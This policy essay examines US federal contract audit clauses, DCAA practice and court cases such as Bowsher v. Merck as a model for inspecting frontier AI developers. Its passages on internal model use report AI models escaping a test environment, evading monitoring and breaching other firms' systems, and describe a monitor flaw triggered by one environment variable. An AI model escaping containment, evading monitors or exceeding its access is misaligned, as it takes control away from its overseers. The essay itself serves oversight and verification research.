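# Audit and inspection clauses in government contracts as a model for verifying frontier AI developers

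## Why contracts are a possible route to inspecting AI developers

Many United States government contracts with private firms include audit or inspection rights. An audit right lets officials examine a firm's records, while an inspection right lets them enter its premises, examine its systems or question its staff. In December 2025, federal procurement officials estimated in a Federal Register notice, *Information Collection; Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit*, that 16,474 contractors a year would have to respond to requests under the main audit clauses, at a little over three hours of work each.

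Outsiders have no comparable routine for checking frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Verification means having access to evidence and using it to check whether a developer keeps to a rule, a promise or an international agreement. At present, much of it depends on the company's word. Some of these companies already sell to federal agencies, so their contracts are an obvious place to look for a way to inspect them.

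### What a verifier would need to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into two tasks. The first is to check what the developer has declared, such as whether its models came from the training runs it described and whether its reported test results are true. The second is to check that the developer has not left out any large computation, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, in either a known data center or a hidden one. The second task is harder, because a company can provide accurate records of nine training runs and omit a tenth.

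Inspections of training runs and computing use would rely on what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call compute accounting: logs of how the company allocated its computing, records of each training run, the hardware configuration, and a reconciliation of the computing the company declared with the computing its logs show. They warn that compute accounting is technically hard to do well, and that less thorough audits will probably have to take a company's figures on trust.

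A different worry is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Brundage and colleagues mention someone taking weights out of a data center on a USB stick, a small act that is hard to detect and has big consequences. To judge that risk, a verifier needs to inspect access controls and security practices, and probably the building.

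Safety test results mean little unless the verifier also has the prompts, scoring rules and logs, partly because these can show whether the company picked out its best results. It also helps to test a version of the model with few safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects its signatories to give outside evaluators such versions for monitoring after release. If a developer has promised to follow a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), the verifier needs more information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the model's architecture, its training data, the filters on its outputs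 and how the company uses it.

Inspection also needs to cover models used only inside the company, because problems can start there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own research and engineering. In July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their closed environment, evaded monitoring and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests. An inspector who could test only released products would have seen none of these incidents.

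Inspectors can also get evidence from a developer's staff. Baker and colleagues treat staff interviews and whistleblower programs as separate layers of verification, and note that these need little new technology, unlike monitoring devices attached to chips. How well interviews work is uncertain and depends on whether people complicit in a violation can lie without giving themselves away.

### Why the evidence is on private premises

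Nearly all of this information sits on the company's own machines, and there are good reasons to keep much of it there. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief steal them. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues doubt that public disclosure can ever be enough, and argue for auditors who see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

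Some of the evidence comes from testing systems rather than reading documents. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a software setting, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that monitoring became much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a replica for remote testing, but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the tester would have had to trust that the replica matched a live system that keeps changing. Remote testing also means sending login credentials over the internet, which exposes them to theft, so on-site evaluation may be safer for the company.

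How much access is enough depends on how much one distrusts the company. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and a contract right that is good enough for the lowest could be nearly useless for the highest. At the lowest level, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system, relies heavily on what staff say, and cannot detect undisclosed training runs or intentional concealment. They guess this would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the highest level, meant for purposes such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China, several independent teams can inspect training data and weights, interview staff, and visit facilities on short notice. In January 2026 they judged that this level was not yet feasible, and would be possible by late 2027 only if serious investment began soon.

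### Law, goodwill or a signed contract

A government can get through the door by force of law, by invitation, or because the firm agreed to it in a contract.

Inspection is usually compulsory in dangerous or sensitive industries. American law provides for on-site inspectors at nuclear power plants, banks and meat plants, but as of early December 2026, no federal statute gives the government a general right to inspect frontier AI developers. Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and California requires them to provide regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither requirement provides for federal inspectors on site.

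Congress may change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills under consideration on December 4. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would embed government evaluators inside the companies, but it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It could also stall. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

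Developers have so far given evaluators more access voluntarily than under government contracts. Besides METR's three weeks at Anthropic, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating the Hugging Face incident. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. The White House has a voluntary accord with the leading developers and wants them to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

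But a developer that hosts a voluntary inspection decides what the investigators see. At OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues, who favor such visits, even raise the possibility of exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are released. A company under commercial pressure can also change its mind about allowing inspections, and a company that never promised to allow them has no commitment to keep.

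A firm that signs a government contract with an inspection clause agrees in advance to admit inspectors in exchange for payment. It chooses whether to bid, whereas a statute would compel it to allow inspection. Once the firm has signed, refusing inspection is a breach, and the government can respond by withholding payment or ending the contract. A chief executive's public promise gives the government no comparable leverage. An agency can also add a clause to its next contract without waiting for Congress to pass a bill, within the limits of existing law.

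The main weakness of this approach is that a contract binds only the firms that sign it. Brundage and colleagues, who see procurement as a potential "middle-ground" between industry-wide mandates and government inaction, concede that not every frontier developer sells to the government. They name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that may not prioritize releasing products to anyone. A developer with something to hide can also turn the contract down. A firm that does sign agrees only to what the clause covers, so the approach's usefulness depends heavily on what existing clauses cover.

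### How the government buys

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for purchases by federal agencies. It sets out how to run a purchase and which standard clauses the contracting officer, the official who can sign, change and end a contract for the government, should include. Contracting officers usually insert a numbered standard audit clause rather than write their own. The most important one for negotiated contracts is FAR 52.215-2, *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020).

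The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is being rewritten. The White House's Office of Management and Budget calls the rewrite the most significant since the FAR was created more than four decades ago (OMB, 2026). In 2025 the council in charge of the FAR began posting model class deviations, which are ready-made departures from the standard rules for whole categories of contracts. Virtually all agencies have adopted them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By September 2026 the council had issued eight of the twelve formal proposals that will replace the old text. Anyone reading a FAR clause today has to check whether the contracting agency still uses that version.

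How much the government can inspect depends heavily on how it pays. Under a fixed-price contract, the price does not depend on the firm's actual costs, so the government has little reason to examine its records. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the firm's allowable costs and therefore has a strong reason to check them. Other types fall in between. Time-and-materials and labor-hour contracts pay for hours worked at agreed rates, incentive contracts tie the firm's profit to targets such as cost, and price-redeterminable contracts allow the price to be revised later. Under all of these except the plain fixed-price contract, the standard clause lets the contracting officer audit cost records and inspect the plants that do the work. A fixed-price contractor can still be audited if it had to submit certified cost or pricing data, meaning cost facts that it must certify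 as accurate, complete and current when the two sides agree on the price of certain contracts.

Commercial products and services, meaning the kinds sold to the public, come under lighter rules. According to the Federal Register notice's summary, the standard commercial terms give the Comptroller General, who audits for Congress, the right to examine records, but they leave out the contracting officer's cost audit. A subscription to an AI model would probably count as a commercial service, much as office software does, and the September proposals would further cut the requirements for commercial purchases.

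A government contract can require the main contractor to put a clause into its subcontracts, so that the government's rights extend beyond the firm it deals with. This requirement is called a flow-down. The standard audit clause has one for larger subcontracts of the kinds that would trigger an audit. Flow-downs could matter a good deal for AI, because an agency may get a model through a cloud company or a defense contractor without signing anything with the developer.

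Different agencies inspect contractors for different purposes. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits contractors' costs and cost systems for the Pentagon and advises the contracting officer, who makes the decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, has separate rights under the standard clauses, including a right in negotiated contracts to interview current employees about the transactions. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), rather than DCAA or GAO, checks how contractors guard secrets. It inspects most companies that hold a facility clearance, which is an official finding that a company may have access to classified information. Of the three agencies' work, DCSA's is the closest to checking whether an AI developer protects its model weights properly.

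Most of the audit rules in government contracts exist for financial reasons. According to the Federal Register notice, contractors keep records so that the government can oversee contracts, verify prices and reimburse costs. An auditor can therefore ask how an engineer's hours related to the contract, but it is much less clear that the same auditor can ask about a training run the company paid for itself, or about the behavior of a model that no agency has bought. Still, someone verifying AI developers would want the methods these auditors use, which include advance consent, plant visits, interviews and duties that extend to subcontractors. It is an open question which of these methods carry over to frontier developers and which make sense only for checking bills.

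## How the standard audit and records clauses work

The main audit clause, 52.215-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, starts by defining records very broadly. They cover books, documents, accounting procedures and "other data" of any type and in any form, including computer data. Read literally, this definition would include a developer's training logs and perhaps its model weights. But the clause gives officials access to these records only through four of its paragraphs, each limited to certain circumstances.

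| Paragraph | When it applies | Who gets access | What they may examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Costs | Cost-reimbursement, incentive, time-and-materials, labor-hour and price-redeterminable contracts | Contracting officer | Records of costs claimed or expected; plants doing the work |
| (c) Certified data | The firm had to submit certified cost or pricing data | Contracting officer | Records of the proposal, negotiations, pricing and performance |
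| (d) Comptroller General | Any contract with the basic clause, including fixed-price ones | Comptroller General | "Directly pertinent" records of transactions under the contract; current employees |
| (e) Reports | The contract requires cost, funding or performance reports | Contracting officer | Records behind the reports |

### Costs, plants and reports

Paragraph (b) is the only one that lets the government enter a plant. It requires the firm to keep records that properly reflect its costs, including indirect costs such as overhead. On defense contracts the auditor is usually from DCAA, which can also subpoena records. The contracting officer may visit the firm's plants at all reasonable times, but only those, "or parts of them, engaged in performing the contract". The clause does not define a plant. A data center that runs a model for an agency under such a contract would probably count,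 but a neighboring hall where the company trains its next model probably would not. Because the visit is part of a right to check costs, an inspector would have a weak basis for asking how staff protect the model weights.

Paragraph (c) lets the officer check certified data against the firm's records of the proposal and negotiations, including its computations and projections.

The little-noticed paragraph (e) may be the most interesting for someone verifying an AI developer. Whatever the pricing method, if the contract requires reports, the officer may examine the supporting records to judge both the reported data and the procedures that produced them. If a contract required a developer to report security incidents or test results, paragraph (e) might let the officer examine the logs behind those reports. A developer could object that "performance reports" in the clause means ordinary progress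 reports, and it might win.

### The Comptroller General's right

Paragraph (d) gives the Comptroller General access to directly pertinent records of transactions under the contract or a subcontract, regardless of how the government pays. The Comptroller General may also interview current employees, but not former ones, who may be freer to talk. The paragraph does not require a firm to make or keep any record that it would not otherwise keep in the ordinary course of business or under another law. So it would not require a developer to start logging how its own staff use an unreleased model.

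Congress created this right in 1951 in nearly identical provisions for defense and civilian purchases, now 10 U.S.C. 3841 (formerly section 2313) and 41 U.S.C. 4706. The original text covered only records, and Congress added the interview right later. Until 1980, the GAO could enforce its access only by suing to make the firm perform its contract. Since then, it has been able to issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

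The GAO has used the right sparingly. Feldman (1984), in *The Comptroller General's Authority to Examine Contractor Books and Records*, put the usual number at 100 to 150 contracts a year. Feldman also expected courts to read the Comptroller General's clause into a contract if it had been left out by mistake. A court had done this with another mandatory clause in a 1963 case, *G.L. Christian & Associates*, after the contracting officer omitted it.

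### How long and how far down

Under paragraph (f), the firm must make the records available at its office for reading and copying until three years after final payment. Other FAR rules can shorten that period, and statutes or other clauses can lengthen it. If the government ends the contract early, the three years run from the final settlement. Records that bear on a dispute must stay available until the dispute is over. Three years is long enough to check an invoice, but it may be too short if the model, or a later model built from it, stays in use long after the contract ends.

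The flow-down in paragraph (g) applies to subcontracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, the dollar limit under which agencies may use quicker purchasing methods. The subcontract must also be one of the types listed in paragraph (b), or require certified data or reports. The subcontractor has to include the clause in its own qualifying subcontracts, so the clause can reach subcontractors several tiers down. A developer that licenses its model to a defense contractor for a flat fee, with no certified data or reports required, would not receive the clause.

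A broader version, Alternate I, was written in 2009 for contracts funded by that year's economic stimulus, when Congress was worried about where the money went. It drops the word "directly" and extends access to agencies' inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. It also allows interviews with any officer or employee and applies to all subcontracts, although inspectors general cannot use it to interview subcontractors' officers or employees.

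Officials expect the ordinary clauses to impose little burden. In the December 2025 Federal Register notice, they estimated 52,344 responses a year at one hour each. An hour may be a fair estimate for pulling an invoice from a file, but it doesn't indicate how much work a real investigation would take.

### The $10 million threshold

How often paragraph (c) applies depends on a dollar threshold that Congress has just raised. For contracts signed after June 30, 2026, firms must certify their cost or pricing data only above $10 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). (TINA is the Truth in Negotiations Act, the old name of the statute that requires the data.) The threshold had been $2.5 million since October 2025, when an inflation adjustment raised it from $2 million (Redstone GCI, *2026 NDAA Increases the Truthful Cost or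 Pricing Data Act (TINA) Threshold*).

The $2.5 million threshold still applies to older contracts and, generally, to modifications of them. It can also apply to a new subcontract if the main contract predates July 2026. Both thresholds will therefore be in use for years. The FAR still gave the lower one in July 2026, but the statute applies anyway.

It is less clear how far the new figure applies beyond the Pentagon. The amendment changed 10 U.S.C. 3702, a defense statute, and Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the increase applies to defense contracts. National Law Review's *FY2026 NDAA Commercial Reset Defense Contracting* says it applies to contracts and subcontracts, without specifying defense.

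Before July, a firm with a $6 million fixed-price defense contract had to certify its cost data and open its pricing records to audit, unless an exemption applied. It no longer has to do either. The contracting officer can still ask for uncertified data to judge whether the price is fair, but paragraph (c) does not cover such data. Above $10 million, a firm whose certified data prove defective still faces a price cut with interest, and possibly a suit under the False Claims Act, the main statute against defrauding the government.

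Defense contractors can also grant access to their records before any contract exists, when they ask the Pentagon to agree on labor and overhead rates for future work. DoD (2026) provides a checklist for such requests, which includes a sentence granting the right to examine any records that would permit an adequate evaluation of the rates, even records not mentioned in the request.

### Sealed bids and commercial sales

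When an agency buys by sealed bidding, it chooses among competing offers without negotiating, and competition is supposed to keep the price reasonable. The audit clause for these contracts, 52.214-26, is therefore narrow. It applies only when the firm has to submit certified cost or pricing data to price a later modification. The contracting officer and the Comptroller General may then examine the records of that modification, but not those of the original bid. The Comptroller General may also interview current employees about the modification.

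In commercial contracts, the Comptroller General's right has come from a separate paragraph, 52.212-5(d), which provides for the examination of records at the firm's offices. The Federal Register notice's summary includes interviews for the other two clauses, but it includes neither interviews nor plant visits for this one. Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* reported that an August 2025 rewrite deleted all of 52.212-5. The deletion does not repeal the statutes behind the clause, but readers of newer commercial contracts will have to look for the right elsewhere in the terms.

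The formal proposals of June 23, 2026 leave the core audit and records rules unchanged. The law firm Schwabe lists the FAR parts they cover, and the list does not include those on commercial purchases, sealed bidding and negotiation (Parts 12, 14 and 15). The proposals would make audits of termination settlements optional; officials had treated them as effectively mandatory above certain amounts. They would also make every FAR section not required by statute expire after four years unless the FAR Council renews it. This should not affect the Comptroller General's access, which rests on statute.

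The next round of proposed rules, on September 18, included Parts 12 and 15. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers both parts and their associated clauses. According to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the council should issue a final set before the end of the year. HHS, the federal health department, says the council's interim versions of Parts 14 and 15 date from September 2025, and DoD has required its contracting officers to use the rewritten Part 15 since March 16, 2026. The 2020 wording of 52.215-2 was still the codified text in March 2026, but a contract signed since then may contain different wording.

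### Merck's refusal

The 1951 statutes did not define "directly pertinent", and courts disagreed about the phrase for years. In *Hewlett-Packard* (1967), a federal appeals court allowed the GAO to see the materials, labor and overhead costs behind four fixed-price Air Force contracts. The later cases all arose from a single inquiry into drug prices.

In 1971 Senator Gaylord Nelson, then holding hearings on competition in the drug industry, suggested that the Comptroller General use the access clauses to examine drug companies' costs. The GAO tried a voluntary study first. Merck and five other companies cooperated with the first phase, which collected background data, but Merck was uneasy about handing over cost figures without a firm promise of confidentiality. The GAO initially agreed to keep company data anonymous, but Nelson and Senator Edward Kennedy insisted that only publication would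 serve their purpose. In August 1974 the Comptroller General sent all six companies formal demands under the access clauses in contracts they had already signed.

Merck had four such contracts, three with the Defense Supply Agency and one with the Veterans' Administration. All were fixed-price sales of ordinary drugs, at prices based on Merck's catalog or otherwise set by competition. The parties had not negotiated, and the contracting officers had not asked for cost data. Merck had charged the government its lowest price, and the government later conceded that it had no reason to suspect fraud or unreasonable prices. The GAO still wanted records of materials, labor, overhead and other corporate costs, plus support for the prices, but Merck refused and sued.

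Four of the other companies went to court, and the results conflicted. In *Eli Lilly* (1978) and *Abbott* (1979), one appeals court held that the GAO could see even general research and marketing costs if they contributed significantly to the price. In *Bristol* (1977), a trial judge in New York limited access to costs closely tied to the products sold, which was roughly the limit the company had offered. Two appeals courts followed that approach, one of them in *SmithKline* (1981). Only Hoffman-LaRoche let the auditors in. According to Merck, they stayed from July 1975 to July 1977 and had not finished when the company ended its cooperation.

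The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1983) by adopting the *Bristol* line. The GAO could examine records of Merck's direct costs (raw materials, labor, quality control, factory overhead, royalties and delivery), but not records of research and development, marketing, distribution or administration, except where Merck had allocated those costs to the contract.

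Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices, started from the word "directly". The 1951 bill originally said only "pertinent", and Representative Clare Hoffman, an opponent, got "directly" added to limit what he called "snooping". The bill's sponsor, Representative Porter Hardy, wanted the GAO to be able to detect waste as well as fraud. The majority tried to respect both men's aims. Direct costs affect the price closely enough that the GAO needs them to judge whether the government got a fair deal. Indirect costs also affect the price, but accountants can divide them among products only somewhat arbitrarily, and examining them would expose much of the firm's private business.

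The government had argued that records of every Merck expense were pertinent because its payments went into the company's general revenues and so helped to cover every expense. O'Connor replied that this reasoning would open to inspection records of raw materials for an unrelated drug, or of an investment in another company's stock. GAO officials had also weakened the agency's case by acknowledging, in 1967, 1969 and 1970, limits on the power it now claimed.

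### The dissents and the critics

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had barred auditors from the records that mattered most. Direct costs might be as little as 9 percent of a drug's price, so an auditor confined to them could hardly tell whether the price was fair. White would have let the GAO examine any cost record it could show had a "direct and substantial impact" on the price, and let courts step in if a demand became too burdensome. The majority rejected this approach in favor of a bright line, because a case-by-case test would send the parties back to court over every disputed file.

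Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have denied the government access even to the direct-cost records. Blackmun argued that the statute required records to be pertinent to the contract, and that the majority had instead accepted records pertinent to the product. The government had agreed to a catalog price without asking about costs, and would have paid the same whether Merck's costs were 1 percent or 100 percent of that price. In his view, officials who wanted cost data could ask for them in the next negotiation.

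Feldman sided with White, arguing that the majority gave far too much weight to Hoffman, who opposed the bill, and too little to Hardy, whose examples of what the GAO would uncover included wasteful administrative costs. His more practical objection was that if the GAO can see research costs only when the firm has allocated them to a contract, a firm that wants privacy has every reason not to allocate them. The majority's answer was that without the allocation the GAO would have no access to such records, so any it does get are a windfall. That is logically sound, but the contractor's bookkeeping still partly determines what the auditor sees.

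Feldman proposed a new statute that would have covered all records likely to have a substantial connection to the contract, expressly named research and development, and made the contractor prove that a record fell outside it. Forty years later, 52.215-2 still has the words "directly pertinent". Feldman's version would have been much better for inspectors, but it would probably also have caused much of the litigation that the majority feared.

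### A developer's research records

A frontier developer that sells subscriptions at a fixed price is in roughly Merck's position. Running the model for an agency is a direct cost, but the research staff, experiments and abandoned training runs serve every customer, so the clause doesn't give auditors access to records of what they cost. It also doesn't cover records of models the company has never sold, including those it uses only internally. If a company declared nine training runs and left out a tenth, an auditor under this clause would have no way to find it.

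It is less clear whether the Comptroller General can see records of the training run that produced the model the agency bought. In one footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court majority defined indirect costs as those "not directly attributable to a particular product", and White took this to mean that records of research on the specific product sold were open to inspection. Elsewhere the majority made access depend on whether the contractor had allocated the cost. On White's reading, the Comptroller General could see what it cost to train the purchased model, and those records might well show how much computing the run used. If access depends on allocation, the developer can keep those records closed by never allocating the cost.

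The result would be different under a contract that reimburses indirect costs. The majority remarked that a firm claiming full reimbursement for those costs can hardly complain when the GAO inspects the records behind the claim. A developer would open its research cost records to inspection if it charged the government a share of its general research as overhead, but not if it paid for that research itself.

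Two other parts of the decision help a verifier. Merck had objected that two senators had prompted the GAO to study the whole industry, and that this was its real aim. Seven justices held that this did not matter, because the GAO may combine records it lawfully obtains under separate contracts to study an industry. It could do the same with AI companies. Secrecy does not automatically prevent access either. As Feldman reads it, the trial court's order implicitly let the GAO see Merck's trade secrets while restricting publication.

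The drug cases also concerned only cost records. Feldman points out that the statutory wording also covers other records directly pertinent to a contract, such as those showing whether the firm did what it promised. Even Blackmun, who took the narrowest view, accepted access to records needed to verify a contract's terms and the representations behind it. Merck had promised only to deliver drugs at a price. If a developer promised in its contract to guard its model's weights to a certain standard, or stated how it had trained the model, the records that would confirm or refute this would be pertinent to the contract even under Blackmun's test.

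## How defense auditors get access and what happens when a firm refuses

The standard clauses give the government a right to see records, but an official has to request them. On defense contracts, that official usually comes from the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which by its own count oversees about 9,000 contractors. DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis* lists 3,778 authorized staff, about nine in ten of them auditors, and $707.9 million in funding.

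In October 2025 the agency reorganized into three directorates, for air, land and sea. Before that, some directorates, with about 300 staff each, had specialized in one or two giant companies, and one dealt only with Boeing.

### Auditors who work inside the firm

At the largest contractors, DCAA auditors work from an on-site office, which the agency's *Contract Audit Manual* (October 2024 edition) calls a resident office. The agency opens one where the audit work is continuous and large enough to need a full-time staff with its own manager. Auditors who stay at one company learn how it operates and how its management thinks, which makes their audits quicker and better. Someone inspecting an AI developer would gain even more from this familiarity, since the flaw METR found was hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

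The audit clause, FAR 52.215-2, does not mention office space for auditors at a firm's site. DCAA infers a right to it from the clause's terms on plant visits and on making records available at the firm's office. If a firm objects, DCAA cannot compel it to provide the space and has to go to the administrative contracting officer, who manages the contract after signing.

Auditors who will see classified information have to send written notice of their identity, their security clearance, and the purpose and dates of the visit. Resident auditors normally send one blanket notice a year. Under the manual, auditors planning an ordinary visit should check whether the contracting office already has the information, then telephone the firm as a courtesy. This advance notice probably does little harm to an audit of last year's payroll, but it would matter more to an inspector who wanted to see how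 a developer guards its model weights on a normal day.

### Asking for records

The manual tells auditors to begin informally and to be ready to explain why they need a record. They should ask for something specific, such as the general ledger for a particular year, because this ties the request to a particular audit and avoids a long argument about the request's merits. An auditor who doesn't know which records exist asks for a list. A verifier could likewise start by asking a developer for a list of its training runs, though the list might be incomplete.

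DCAA claims access in its manual to cost records and also to company policies, management reports, board minutes and staff, wherever these bear on the costs charged to contracts. A firm may sometimes ask DCAA to put a request in writing, but DCAA will not let it require this every time.

Auditors also refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements, which could appear to limit their access. The manual calls them unnecessary because officials who disclose trade secrets already face up to a year in prison and the loss of their job under a criminal statute. Those penalties might not reassure a frontier developer whose secrets are worth billions of dollars. The developer would probably be more reassured by DCAA's practice of reading original records on the firm's premises and copying only what the audit needs.

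### What counts as a refusal

A firm can obstruct an audit without refusing outright, so the manual treats other conduct as a denial of access, including recurring delays, limits on copying, repeated failure to meet agreed dates, and withholding all or part of the firm's internal audits. A firm also denies access if it provides reports from a database but won't let auditors test the database with their own software. That rule would be valuable in an AI inspection, where a company could otherwise choose which logs to export.

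The manual distinguishes a pattern of delay from an occasional unavoidable delay, such as when a key employee is ill. When auditors see a pattern, they record whom they asked, what they asked for, and when they got it.

Legal privilege is harder to deal with. If a firm claims that a document is a confidential communication with its lawyers, DCAA asks for the reasons in writing and for other information it could use instead. If that fails, DCAA waits for a senior executive to assert the privilege in writing, then takes the matter to the firm's top management and to DCAA's own lawyers. According to the manual, judges rarely order firms to produce such documents. An AI developer that ran its incident investigations through its lawyers could try to withhold the records on the same grounds.

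When a firm says that it has lost or destroyed the records, DCAA asks for a detailed written explanation from a senior executive, tells the contracting officer how much it can still audit, and stops treating the matter as a denial of access. This leniency is workable in a cost audit because a firm that cannot support a cost may not get paid for it. It would be a serious gap in a search for a hidden training run, because the developer may want the logs to be missing.

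When a firm denies access, the auditor first raises it with a company official who has the authority to decide, and the two sides try to settle it at the lowest possible level. If they fail, DCAA sends the firm a formal written request, then a formal notice that the firm has denied access. The regional office can then ask headquarters for a subpoena, which DCAA's director can issue. The subpoena power covers the records of costs and certified data that the standard clause already opens to audit, but not records for a plain fixed-price contract without certified data.

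### Two subpoenas at Newport News

Congress gave DCAA its subpoena power in the mid-1980s, and the agency soon used it against Newport News Shipbuilding, a Virginia company that built and repaired Navy ships. In 1988, a federal appeals court decided two resulting disputes, which lawyers call *Newport News I* and *Newport News II*.

In October 1986 DCAA demanded the work of the company's nine internal auditors, including their schedules, working papers and reports, and a record of what management had done about their recommendations. The auditors reviewed how well each department worked and advised management on improvements. DCAA already had a large staff at the shipyard and could see all the costs of the internal audits, but it had never asked for the auditors' conclusions.

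The company did about 98 percent of its work for the government, and DCAA argued that this alone entitled the agency to the audits. Wilkinson (1988) wrote for the court in *United States of America v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* that the argument had some common sense but no support in the statutes. The court affirmed the trial judge's refusal to enforce the subpoena.

Wilkinson looked at why Congress had let the Pentagon audit contractors' books. Senator Harry Byrd had proposed the right in 1948, after a scandal over General Bennett Meyers, who apparently had a financial interest in an aircraft parts firm. The firm had allegedly charged Meyers's use of a Cadillac and a $10,000 redecoration of his apartment as business expenses. Wilkinson concluded that Congress wanted auditors to check whether a firm had really incurred its costs, not to investigate how efficiently it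 was run. The statutes therefore gave access to objective facts about particular contracts, such as invoices and time logs. The internal audits dealt with departments rather than contracts, and contained their writers' opinions.

DCAA also argued that it had to read the internal audits to judge whether the audit department's costs were proper, because the government paid part of those costs as overhead. Wilkinson replied that the salaries of executives, directors and lawyers were overhead too, so the same reasoning would open all their work to inspection. Wilkinson wrote that DCAA's job was important but did not include running the company.

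The decision left the government two other ways to get such material. The Pentagon's Inspector General, who investigates fraud and waste, has a broader subpoena power, and both sides appeared to accept that it covered these audits. The government could also demand access "by statute or contractual provision" if the authorization was specific. That is probably the most useful remark in either case for anyone drafting an AI clause.

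The second subpoena, of February 1987, asked for tax returns, financial statements and supporting papers from 1983 onward. Newport News handed over its state tax returns but refused the rest, arguing that DCAA could see only the records the company had used to calculate its charges. The trial judge again refused to enforce the subpoena, but the appeals court reversed. In the second *United States of America v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company*, Wilkinson (1988) explained that DCAA may obtain objective factual material that helps it verify costs, including overhead, whether or not the firm relied on it.

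In one of Wilkinson's examples, a contractor charges the government for warehouse space but sublets part of it. The contractor should deduct the rent it receives, and its financial statements would help show whether it did. A tax return can reveal advertising expenses, which the government often does not reimburse, or a hidden connection between the contractor and one of its suppliers. The company objected that the documents were confidential. Wilkinson answered that every auditor asks for confidential information and that DCAA does not publish it or show it to competitors.

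The court sent the case back to the trial court without ordering the company to hand over the documents. It said it could not examine each one itself, and told the trial court to review DCAA's individual requests under the correct test. GAO's *Defense Contract Audits* (2011) overstates this outcome by describing it as upholding enforcement of the subpoena.

### What firms showed DCAA in practice

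The rest of the GAO report is more reliable and is the best evidence of how firms and auditors behaved after these decisions. GAO studied the five largest defense contractors (Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics) and two smaller ones, URS and KBR. Together, the seven held 57 percent of the value of the Pentagon's contracts with major defense companies in 2009, but GAO did not choose them at random and warned against generalizing from them. They completed 1,125 internal audits in 2008 and 2009, and GAO judged 520 relevant to the oversight of defense contracts.

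Six of the seven companies had policies that let the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) see at least some internal audit reports. Four of the six allowed auditors only to read the reports and take notes, with company staff present. Four of the six would also show the working papers behind the reports. The seventh company showed DCAA neither the reports nor the working papers. Even the more open companies decided case by case, and most wanted the request to relate directly to a DCAA audit of a specific contract or proposal. One official said the company would not show DCAA internal audits of its information technology controls, because they might help intruders get into its networks. A frontier developer would surely raise the same objection to showing audits of how it protects its model weights.

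DCAA did not push very hard for companies' internal audit reports. The agency did not generally track its requests or the refusals, but by the companies' count, it asked for 115 of the 520 relevant reports. Of those 115 reports, 44 came from a single company, where one audit team had asked for everything. At another company, DCAA asked for 1 report out of 28. Requests were low partly because five companies supplied little more than the titles of their internal audits, so auditors couldn't tell which ones they needed. Members of three audit teams also didn't think the reports were critical to their work.

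DCAA officials also acknowledged that they had not used their subpoena power to obtain any company documents in the more than two decades since the 1988 decisions, even though the second decision had gone largely in DCAA's favor. A legal right to inspect may be of little use if inspectors have been deterred from using it.

DCAA sometimes persuaded companies to allow more access. One company that had relied on *Newport News I* to refuse all access changed its policy to allow read-only access after DCAA challenged it in 2009. DCAA reported another company's restrictive policy as a weakness in its internal controls, and the company agreed to be more open, though auditors at one office said it continued to refuse access.

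GAO recommended that DCAA track its requests for firms' internal audit reports and consider subpoenas when warranted. Congress was more cautious in section 832 of the January 2013 defense authorization act. The section requires DCAA to record in writing why it needs a report and to keep the request with the firm's response, including any reasons for refusing. It also allows auditors to use a report only to evaluate the firm's internal controls and the reliability of the related business systems.

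The current manual reflects this compromise. It still lists withholding internal audits as a denial of access, but it tells auditors to pursue the reports they need to understand the internal controls relevant to an audit. The firm can still refuse and cite *Newport News I*.

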